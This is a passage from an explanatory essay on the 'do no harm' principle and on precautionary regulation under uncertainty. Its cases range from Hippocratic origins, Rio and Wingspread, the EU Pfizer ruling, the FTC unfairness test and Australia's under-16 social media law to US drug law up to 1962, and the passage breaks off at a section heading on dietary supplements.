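# The do-no-harm principle in regulating new technologies whose harms are not yet understood

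## What "do no harm" means in medicine and in regulation

"Do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics, often given in Latin as *primum non nocere*. It means that a doctor's first concern should be to avoid injuring the patient. Politicians, campaigners and scholars have also applied it to the regulation of new technologies. Officials often have to decide how to protect consumers from a medicine, industrial chemical, online service or AI model before anyone knows how much harm it does. The maxim is ambiguous in regulation because an official can harm people by letting a dangerous product onto the market and also by keeping a useful one off it.

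### Origins of the maxim

The oldest source for "do no harm" is the *Epidemics*, a Greek medical text that tradition credits to Hippocrates and his followers. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* (2021), translates its advice to doctors as "to do good or at least to do no harm". Helping comes first, and avoiding harm is the fallback. The Hippocratic Oath includes a similar promise to abstain from intentional harm. Neither Greek text contains the words "first, do no harm".

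In an 1860 book, the physician Thomas Inman argued against injuring the body in the hope that good would follow. He credited the Latin version of "do no harm" to Thomas Sydenham, a famous seventeenth-century English doctor, so that nobody could dismiss the idea as new-fangled. The pharmacologist Cedric Smith, who published a search for the phrase in 2005, found nothing in print before Inman, and the historian David Wootton concluded that nineteenth-century doctors had invented a tradition.

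Morris, in *Do no harm*, had many more digitised books to search and found earlier cases. Alexis Boyer, household surgeon to Napoleon, used the exact Latin words in 1814 when he warned against operating on cataracts too early, so the phrase was not coined in 1860. Samuel Tissot had written in French in 1779 that avoiding harm must be the first object of medicine. Morris found no good evidence that Sydenham ever used the phrase. He traces its form to the Christian author Lactantius, who wrote around 310, in a passage about justice, that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good. This link is better treated as a good guess, because it rests on similar wording, chiefly in a motto from an 1836 textbook on children's medicine.

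Hippocrates and Lactantius both pair doing good with not doing harm. The short Latin form leaves out doing good, so on its own it can seem to recommend doing nothing. The surgeon Lewis Stimson addressed this problem in 1879, writing that the maxim "is not intended to reduce us to the rank of simple spectators" and that it should spur doctors to better diagnosis and greater skill.

### Non-maleficence and beneficence

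Modern medical ethics divides "do no harm" into non-maleficence, the duty not to inflict harm, and beneficence, the duty to do good. Doctors need both because almost every effective treatment carries some risk. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (2025), adverse drug reactions affect an estimated 17% of hospital patients and account for about 15% of hospital spending. Longo and Armitage (2025), in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*, observe that a doctor can be sure of doing no harm only by doing nothing, which is not a doctor's job. They think the maxim made more sense before the twentieth century, when many treatments left patients worse off.

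Doctors compare a treatment's likely harms with its benefits and with the alternatives. Oncologists give toxic drugs to people whose cancer would otherwise kill them, while a much smaller side effect may rule out a drug for a mild complaint, particularly if a safer drug exists. The comparison also has to include harms of omission, which result from not acting, such as withholding a treatment.

Ethicists disagree about whether the two duties start with equal weight. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* follows the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress in giving all principles equal weight at first and letting the details of each case decide. *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* ranks non-maleficence above the rest, and gives the example of a patient with minor pain who asks for a massive dose of morphine, which the doctor must refuse. This example only weakly supports the ranking,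 because it sets harm against the patient's wishes and the dose would do little good anyway. Chemotherapy is a better test because it sets harm against a large benefit, and doctors accept the harm.

Public policy complicates the principle because it can harm some people to benefit others. A cancer patient who suffers a treatment's side effects also receives its benefit, and can consent to the exchange. But a ban on smoking in public places, the example used in *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics*, may harm individual smokers while preventing greater harm across the population. New products often divide people in a similar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come later and fall on the public at large.

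### Makers and governments

In technology policy, speakers have used "do no harm" to mean both that makers should not sell what may injure people and that governments should not regulate what they may damage by doing so.

The best-known case of the advice to governments is US President Clinton's speech on internet commerce on 30 November 1998. In *Remarks on Electronic Commerce*, Clinton (1998) promised that his administration would "first do no harm", meaning it would do nothing that might keep new technologies from improving ordinary people's lives. He then promised to help create conditions in which the technology could succeed. Lactantius also put avoiding harm before doing good, but in Clinton's version the government is the doctor and the industry is the patient that its treatment may hurt.

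The policy behind the speech was the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the White House issued in 1997, alongside a directive from Clinton dated 1 July. It has five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments do have to act, they should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple.
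4. Governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet, and should not assume that rules made for telephones, radio and television will fit it.
5. The legal framework should be consistent across borders.

The White House defended these principles partly on the grounds that online business models change so fast that a rule is likely to be out of date by the time it takes effect. It also argued that unnecessary rules would reduce supply and raise prices. Some governments were already moving towards new taxes, licences and limits on content. The framework calls these "harmful actions" and describes pre-empting them "before they take root" as a strong motive for the whole strategy. This is itself a precautionary argument, because the White House wanted to act against rules it suspected would be harmful before most of them existed.

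Both the framework and the speech accept some rules. The framework allows government action against fraud and deceptive selling. It asks industry to protect children's data, warns that government may step in otherwise, and commits the administration to reconsider its approach to privacy if self-regulation fails. For electronic payments, it prefers to monitor experiments case by case, but says the market may not deal with every problem in the longer run. By the time of the speech, Congress had passed a law on children's privacy online. Clinton also asked his commerce secretary to work with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to give people the same protection online as in a shopping mall. Still, the default was freedom to launch, which is close to what later writers call permissionless innovation.

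### The precautionary principle

The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Stronger versions require proof of safety first. Aronson traces the principle to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which influenced clean-air instructions in 1964 and then a 1974 law that permitted only unavoidable emissions. The term first appeared in English in 1982.

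Two texts show how widely versions of the precautionary principle differ. Governments adopted Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a version agreed by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at a three-day meeting that January.

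| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" |
| State of the evidence | No "full scientific certainty" | Some causal links "not fully established scientifically" |
| Duty | Not to use missing certainty as a reason for delay | Precautionary measures "should be taken" |
| Cost | Measures are to be "cost-effective", and states act "according to their capabilities" | No mention |
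| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public" |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a regulator who sees a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not justify inaction solely by saying that the science is incomplete. The regulator may still decline to act if every available measure costs too much for what it would achieve. The regulator must also show that a threat exists, since Principle 15 places no duty on the maker.

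Wingspread asks for a good deal more. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, a regulator who sees the threat should take measures, and the maker has to produce the evidence. In its commentary the Science and Environmental Health Network goes further and writes that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Few medicines could meet that standard. The statement itself is looser. It does not specify a ban, so a warning label or a duty to monitor might satisfy it, and it calls for an open process that examines all the alternatives, "including no action". It is silent on how much proof the maker must bring. (European Union law attaches tests of its own to precautionary action; its 2002 food law, for instance, allows only provisional measures.)

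Clinton spoke ten months after the Wingspread meeting. He and the meeting's participants were considering technologies whose effects lay mostly in the future, but they drew opposite conclusions about who should hold back in the meantime.

### Risk and uncertainty

Which default is wiser depends partly on what the regulator knows. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes; under uncertainty, the decision-maker does not. Risk allows arithmetic. Suppose trials show that a drug saves 30 of every 1,000 patients and kills 2. The expected gain is 28 lives per 1,000, and anyone who wants to refuse the drug because of the two deaths needs a further argument. The general method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

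Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Under uncertainty, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are unknown. The British scholar David Collingridge called a worse condition ignorance. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that nobody in that position can know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

Some people would assign a probability anyway. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that has never happened. The disagreement surfaced when a few experts suggested that new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth, while others called the idea remotely implausible or impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* remarks that whether people call such a danger extremely unlikely or unknowable is a good indication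 of how Bayesian they are. The experiments went ahead and the Earth survived, which is consistent with both a sound safety assessment and luck.

### Rules before harm and remedies after it

A government can set rules before harm occurs, such as a licence or a compulsory test, or provide remedies afterwards, such as compensation and fines. The Rio Declaration includes both. Principle 17 calls for an environmental impact assessment of proposed activities likely to do significant damage, and Principle 13 calls on states to develop law on liability and compensation for victims. The 1997 framework favoured remedies, including contract law, prosecution of fraud and redress for customers.

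Remedies can be based on better information, because investigators can study an injury that has already happened, and remedies don't restrict harmless products. They work well for a shopper who pays for a baseball card on eBay and never receives it. They work less well for cancer and birth defects, the harms the Wingspread participants had in mind. Money does little to repair those injuries, and victims must first prove which product or activity was responsible, which may be close to impossible when the harm took decades to appear.

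### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better information has another drawback, which Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is seldom the case. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

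His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were plain, the car was hard to change because so many other technologies had come to depend on it. Firms and users also acquire an interest in keeping a successful product as it is, so they resist controls.

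Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily, because he did not expect prediction to improve. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his advice. That advice includes keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on any one of them. By the same reasoning, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need specialised infrastructure.

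Croy objects, rightly it seems, that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some estimate of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge denied that anyone could make such an estimate early on. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, or known that one was worth having. Croy argues that ignorance is usually less complete than this. The electric car was new in 1990, yet forecasters could say far more about its consequences than anyone could have said about those of the petrol car in 1908.

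Later experience mostly supports his view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological dangers well, often because a new product did harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to measure. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and engineers build in several layers of backup.

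Regulators have struggled more when the mechanism of harm was new. Chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, were thought harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they deplete the ozone layer. The article therefore treats a new mechanism of harm as a stronger warning sign than a new technology. Control is also difficult where the danger depends on how people use a product, as with smartphones, and where a single name covers many different activities. The article puts artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in this last group. A rule that covers everything under such a name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

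## Deciding whether a suspected harm justifies a rule

A regulator who suspects that a product does harm has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on. Under the Rio and Wingspread texts, officials need not wait for certainty, but neither text includes a procedure for telling a serious suspicion from a weak one. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) test for "unfair" business practices are more specific. The European test permits action on weaker evidence, and the American one gives more weight to what consumers can do to protect themselves.

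### The European Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates the decision to act from the choice of what to do. Before invoking precaution, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Scientists try to identify the hazard, work out how the effect varies with dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine these into a judgement of how likely and severe the harm is. Precaution is relevant only if the risk is still too uncertain to determine after this evaluation.

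Officials then decide whether society should accept the risk. The European Commission calls this an "eminently political" decision and allows that the right response may be to do nothing. Officials should also consider the likely consequences of inaction, and should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. If they do act, they can choose anything from a research programme or a public warning to a ban. Five principles apply to the choice:

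1. Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well.
2. Non-discrimination: comparable situations should receive the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
3. Consistency: the measure should resemble those already in place in similar areas where the scientific data are complete.
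4. Costs and benefits: officials should compare the consequences of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison includes non-economic matters, and public health has more weight than economic interests.
5. Review: officials should re-examine the measure as the science develops. It may stay in force for as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk still seems too high.

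Proportionality is a weaker limit than it sounds because officials compare the measure with a level of protection they chose themselves. A government that chooses a very high level can therefore defend a very strict rule. EU courts defer to this choice and intervene only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of authority. Comparing costs and benefits is probably the more useful check, since it requires officials to consider the harm the measure itself may cause.

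### The Pfizer judgment

The leading court case on the European approach concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Related human medicines might then stop working. In 1998, the Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU laws, withdrew permission for virginiamycin and several other antibiotics.

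Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) reports that the court's president refused to suspend the ban during the case, reasoning that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. Pfizer had a substantial argument, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that using virginiamycin posed no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance (2002) nevertheless upheld the ban, accepting that the Council could depart from the committee's advice if it gave adequate scientific reasons.

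The judgment sets an upper and a lower limit on the evidence a regulator needs. *Precautionary principle*, a note on the case in the *German Law Journal*, quotes both. A risk assessment need not supply conclusive evidence that the risk is real, but a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Virginiamycin fell within the wide range between these limits because scientists had found resistant bacteria and had a plausible account of how resistance could reach people, although nobody had shown how often this happened or how many patients it would injure.

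### The FTC's unfairness test

US law prohibits "unfair" business practices without listing them, because Congress expected any list to go out of date or leave loopholes. In the 1970s the FTC used this prohibition against practices it thought contrary to public policy. It later described this as a misuse that alarmed Congress. The FTC (1980) adopted a narrower test in a policy statement, and Congress wrote a similar one into law in 1994. Under that law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

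Substantial injury usually means loss of money, or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. The 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" and, in most cases, emotional harm. But under a footnote, a small harm to a large number of people can count, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. In one of the FTC's examples, a company gave away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them, and the FTC could act before any child was cut.

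Whether consumers can avoid an injury depends partly on the seller's conduct. The FTC normally expects people to compare products and reject the bad ones. It intervenes when a seller obstructs that choice, for example by withholding information or by taking a furnace apart and refusing to reassemble it until the owner agrees to buy something. People could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but the FTC does not expect them to pay for that.

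The FTC asks whether a practice does more harm than good overall, taking into account the burdens of its own remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Its members have disagreed about which benefits to count, and counting a broader set makes it harder to find any one practice unfair. In a 2014 case about purchases that children made in Apple's app store without their parents' consent, the majority considered the benefits of the specific practice, while a dissenting commissioner thought the majority should have given more weight to the advantages of Apple's wider design.

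Virginiamycin shows how the two tests differ. A shopper could not have avoided resistant bacteria by choosing meat carefully, since the bacteria spread between people, and the benefit, somewhat cheaper meat, was modest. But the FTC test would have been hard to meet because it requires evidence of a significant risk of injury, whereas the Council needed only a scientifically supported possibility of harm that experts could not yet measure. The FTC test is therefore better suited to a practice that is already injuring customers than to a slow harm with an uncertain mechanism.

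### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose regulators must act against any possible threat to health, even if the evidence is thin and the cost is high. Almost any action they take will create another possible threat, and so will doing nothing, which means the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger, often a new or vivid one, and neglect the dangers of the alternatives.

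A rule against any possible threat would have prohibited both using nitrites in bacon and ham and removing them. Nitrites prevent the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, which is often fatal, but they can also react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. US officials considered a ban for this reason in the late 1970s. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that no single substitute had all the useful properties of nitrites.

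One reply is to restrict the principle to unusual situations. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner does this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner requires four conditions:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
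3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

The conditions fit virginiamycin fairly well. The probabilities were unknown, faster-growing livestock was a small gain, and losing an important human medicine would have been serious. They fit a promising cancer drug badly, because patients care a great deal about the possible gain. Gardiner's version therefore avoids paralysis but does not cover many consumer products. The fourth condition also requires regulators to judge probability at least roughly, since they have to decide which disasters are realistic. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes in some cases of uncertainty, so his view is closer to Gardiner's than the objection suggests.

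Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), applies more widely. He treats any usable version of the principle as a combination of a level of evidence, a level of harm and a remedy. A regulator might, for instance, restrict a product when there is a credible scientific mechanism by which it could cause serious illness. Steel also requires consistency, which means the remedy must not itself threaten harm that meets the same levels of evidence and severity. Among the remedies that pass this test, the regulator should choose the one with the lowest cost.

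A total ban on nitrites fails this requirement, because the evidence that botulism kills was at least as good as the evidence about cancer. The US Department of Agriculture's 1978 rule meets it. The rule required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of the cancer-causing chemicals. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these chemicals.

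Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that sets no minimum level of evidence, but not one that sets a level and applies it equally to the product and the remedy. Regulators still have to choose that level, because Steel's requirement does not specify it. If they set it very low, it will rule out every remedy and the paralysis will return, but if they set it very high, they will miss harms like those of leaded petrol.

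### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Critics of precaution also claim that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined this claim, and Hansen and Tickner later expanded the work for the European Environment Agency. The agency's editors had earlier asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

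The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later scientific evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then national ones, then individual studies.

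| Classification by Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Depletion of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Conflict between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

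Two of the four genuine cases were restrictions on a product, and the other two were government programmes. US regulators required a warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not operate in people. The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food. The programmes came in 1971, when officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to do great damage again, and in 1976, when officials set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

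The swine flu programme was the most harmful of the four. Twelve soldiers had caught a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one had died. President Ford said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leading members thought distribution would take too long. Under Steel's requirement they would at least have had to compare the danger of that delay with the danger of injecting 200 million people.

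Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since these include acid rain, the ozone layer and several proven poisons. But the review's figure of 4 false alarms in 88 cases is not an error rate for precaution, because the researchers began with cases that critics had called false alarms rather than with a sample of precautionary rules. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could reach 36.

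The definition also leaves out much of what critics complain about. It does not count a rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk as a false alarm, nor a useful product that a company abandoned before anyone wrote about it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, adds that the researchers called some risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. The list partly supports his complaint, since it classes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that US regulators consider generally safe, as a real risk. But it also classes mad cow disease and its fatal human form as undecided, so the errors do not all favour precaution. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

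### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has acted on a suspected harm without waiting for proof. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children may still use a service without an account if the service allows it.

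The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it eight days later. Researchers were already divided. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of rising mental illness among teenagers. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in a review in *Nature* that most studies had found small associations or none, and that teenagers who were already troubled might use social media more. In October 2024, more than 140 Australian and foreign experts argued in an open letter that an age limit was too blunt an instrument.

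A government-commissioned survey seemed to strengthen the case for an age limit. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, reports the survey's findings that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70% had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. These figures appeared only in 2025, after the vote. They also measure how many children encountered something harmful, not how much injury resulted or how much an age limit would prevent.

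Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, tested some of the assumptions behind the ban. They surveyed 365 adolescents, with an average age of 12.8, in the weeks before it took effect. Those who had used social media, or had started younger, reported more anxiety and depression. The associations were small, and even the strongest predictor, age at first use, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety. Having an account predicted anxiety but did not clearly predict depression. Bilston and colleagues think the results broadly support delaying access. But a survey at one point in time cannot show that delaying access would help, because anxious children may start using social media earlier for other reasons.

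*Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found no support for a simple link between screen time and illness. Risk seems to depend more on the child's vulnerability and on harmful content, including what platforms' algorithms promote. This is a reason to doubt that one rule for all children and all uses is the best remedy, but not that the harm is real.

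#### First results

The first official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compared surveys from just before the law took effect with a follow-up in March and April 2026. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports a main sample of 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on one of the ten services fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

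Weak enforcement explains much of this. Half of the children who still had accounts said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, the evaluation's academic partner, calls this the number most worth remembering in *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*. Another 18.2% said that a platform had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or above. Social Media Today reported that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March, but one child can hold several accounts and open new ones.

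Independent studies found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms three months after the law began. Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The law may have had a small effect on the younger teenagers, since use rose among the older ones it does not cover, but teenagers also tend to use social media more as they grow up.

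A later survey, reported in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), covered 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. In July 2026, 105 of them had kept an account or created one since the law began, and their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and two groups surveyed more than two years apart may differ for many reasons.

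So far the eSafety Commissioner has found little change in children's wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4% of children thought the law had not affected them. But the share who agreed that children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The law may also have had a side effect, as the proportion of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children used messaging services and online games more often than before.

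#### Applying the two tests

Neither test binds Australia, but both help show where its decision was weak. Under the European guidance, the government had identified a potential harm and had more than conjecture to support it. Lawmakers could reasonably treat the causal evidence as unsettled and decide that children deserved a high level of protection. But eight days was very little time for Parliament to examine the science and the alternatives.

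Proportionality is the main difficulty. If harm comes largely from particular content and features, restricting those might protect children equally well and let them stay in contact with friends. The government would need evidence that such restrictions were inadequate, and objective grounds for covering some services but not others that children use in similar ways. The law does better on review, because it requires an independent review within two years of its start. On balance it could probably pass the European test, mostly because that test leaves so much to political judgement.

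The FTC test would be harder to pass. A small harm to many children could count as substantial, but the FTC would have to show that offering accounts to under-16s causes concrete injury or is likely to, and weak correlations with anxiety would not be enough. The argument that families cannot avoid the harm is stronger. A parent can forbid an account, but the child may then lose touch with friends who have one, and 22.6% of parents said before the law began that they felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed. The benefits children get from accounts would also count against a prohibition. A narrower case, such as one against a platform that recommended self-harm videos to children, would have a better chance.

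Steel's requirement also means that if weak evidence of harm to some children justifies the age limit, similar evidence that isolated children lose support because of the limit counts against it. In the official survey, only a small proportion of children reported difficulties such as feeling less connected. That is mildly reassuring, but most children with accounts before the law began had kept them or opened new ones, so few have yet experienced its intended effect.

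The eSafety Commissioner is investigating five platforms, and to strengthen enforcement, ministers announced in June 2026 that they would double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Researchers are also following adolescents over a longer period. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for one such study, with four rounds of surveys. The law may make such research harder, because many scientists recruit 13- to 15-year-olds through platforms that must now exclude them (O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok, 2026, *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*). The official review will probably begin in 2027. If most children who want accounts still have them by then, the review can show how well the law is being enforced, but not whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health.

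## Deciding who must prove that a product is safe

When evidence about a product's safety is missing, whether the product can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce that evidence. The product stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, or stays on sale until the regulator shows that it is harmful. A law also needs a default for when the regulator doesn't decide in time. US drug law changed on both points between 1906 and 1962.

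### US drug law from 1906 to 1962

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 regulated labels. A company could sell a new drug without testing it or asking permission, as long as the label was not false and listed any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as heroin and cocaine, that the drug contained. Officials had to find a violation after the drug was on sale and prove it in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the Act the next year to cover these claims, but officials had to prove that the maker intended to defraud customers, so they were unlikely to win a case against a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy. In *Part I* of its official history, the FDA reports that the government lost several cases over egregious products.

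Selling a dangerous drug was not in itself a violation. In 1934 officials investigated diet products containing dinitrophenol, which raises metabolic rate to dangerous levels and had caused many deaths and injuries. According to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, the officials could not seize the products and could only post warnings.

The case that changed the law began in June 1937, when a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Patients had safely taken the drug as tablets and powder for some time to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".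 *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, which allowed the FDA to charge the company with misbranding. The company would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution". Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. With local officials, they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and those 6 gallons caused all the deaths. The company's owner denied responsibility but later pleaded guilty. The court record in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* gives his fine as $16,800,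 or less than $170 for each person killed.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to test new drugs for safety and send the results to the FDA before selling them. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so delay at the agency worked in the makers' favour. This default mattered because the FDA received more than 1,200 applications in the first year.

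Thalidomide tested the new system. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell this sedative, which doctors in other countries were also giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the clinical evidence was too thin, especially on long-term use. She had to keep finding the application incomplete to stop it from taking effect under the 60-day rule, despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961 health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies, and doctors eventually identified thousands of cases.

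Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide because Merrell had not shown it to be safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, which nobody at the FDA knew in 1960. The weak point of the 1938 law was its loose control over unapproved drugs that companies handed out for "investigational" use. Merrell had distributed more than two million tablets this way. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* puts the number of patients at nearly 20,000 and the number of linked birth defects in the United States at 17.

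The Drug Amendments of 1962 closed this gap and went much further. Companies running trials had to give the FDA full details and, with some exceptions, obtain participants' informed consent. Makers had to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly. To sell a drug, they needed substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that it was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait until the FDA explicitly approved their application. Some proposals for regulating AI models borrow this arrangement.

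The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry, which began in 1959, and the thalidomide disaster gave his stalled bill the support it needed. Safety is still a good argument for the requirement, because a useless drug can kill a patient who would otherwise have taken one that works. The FDA had already used this reasoning after 1938 to demand proof of effectiveness for some drugs against deadly diseases.

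Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA approved drugs on evidence of safety alone. In a later review of these drugs, the agency had classed 2,225 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective by 1984, with 167 still pending. Patients had therefore accepted the side effects of about a third of the drugs reviewed for no benefit. However, the 1962 law may have delayed or prevented some useful drugs, and economists still dispute how many.

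### Dietary supplements and ephedra

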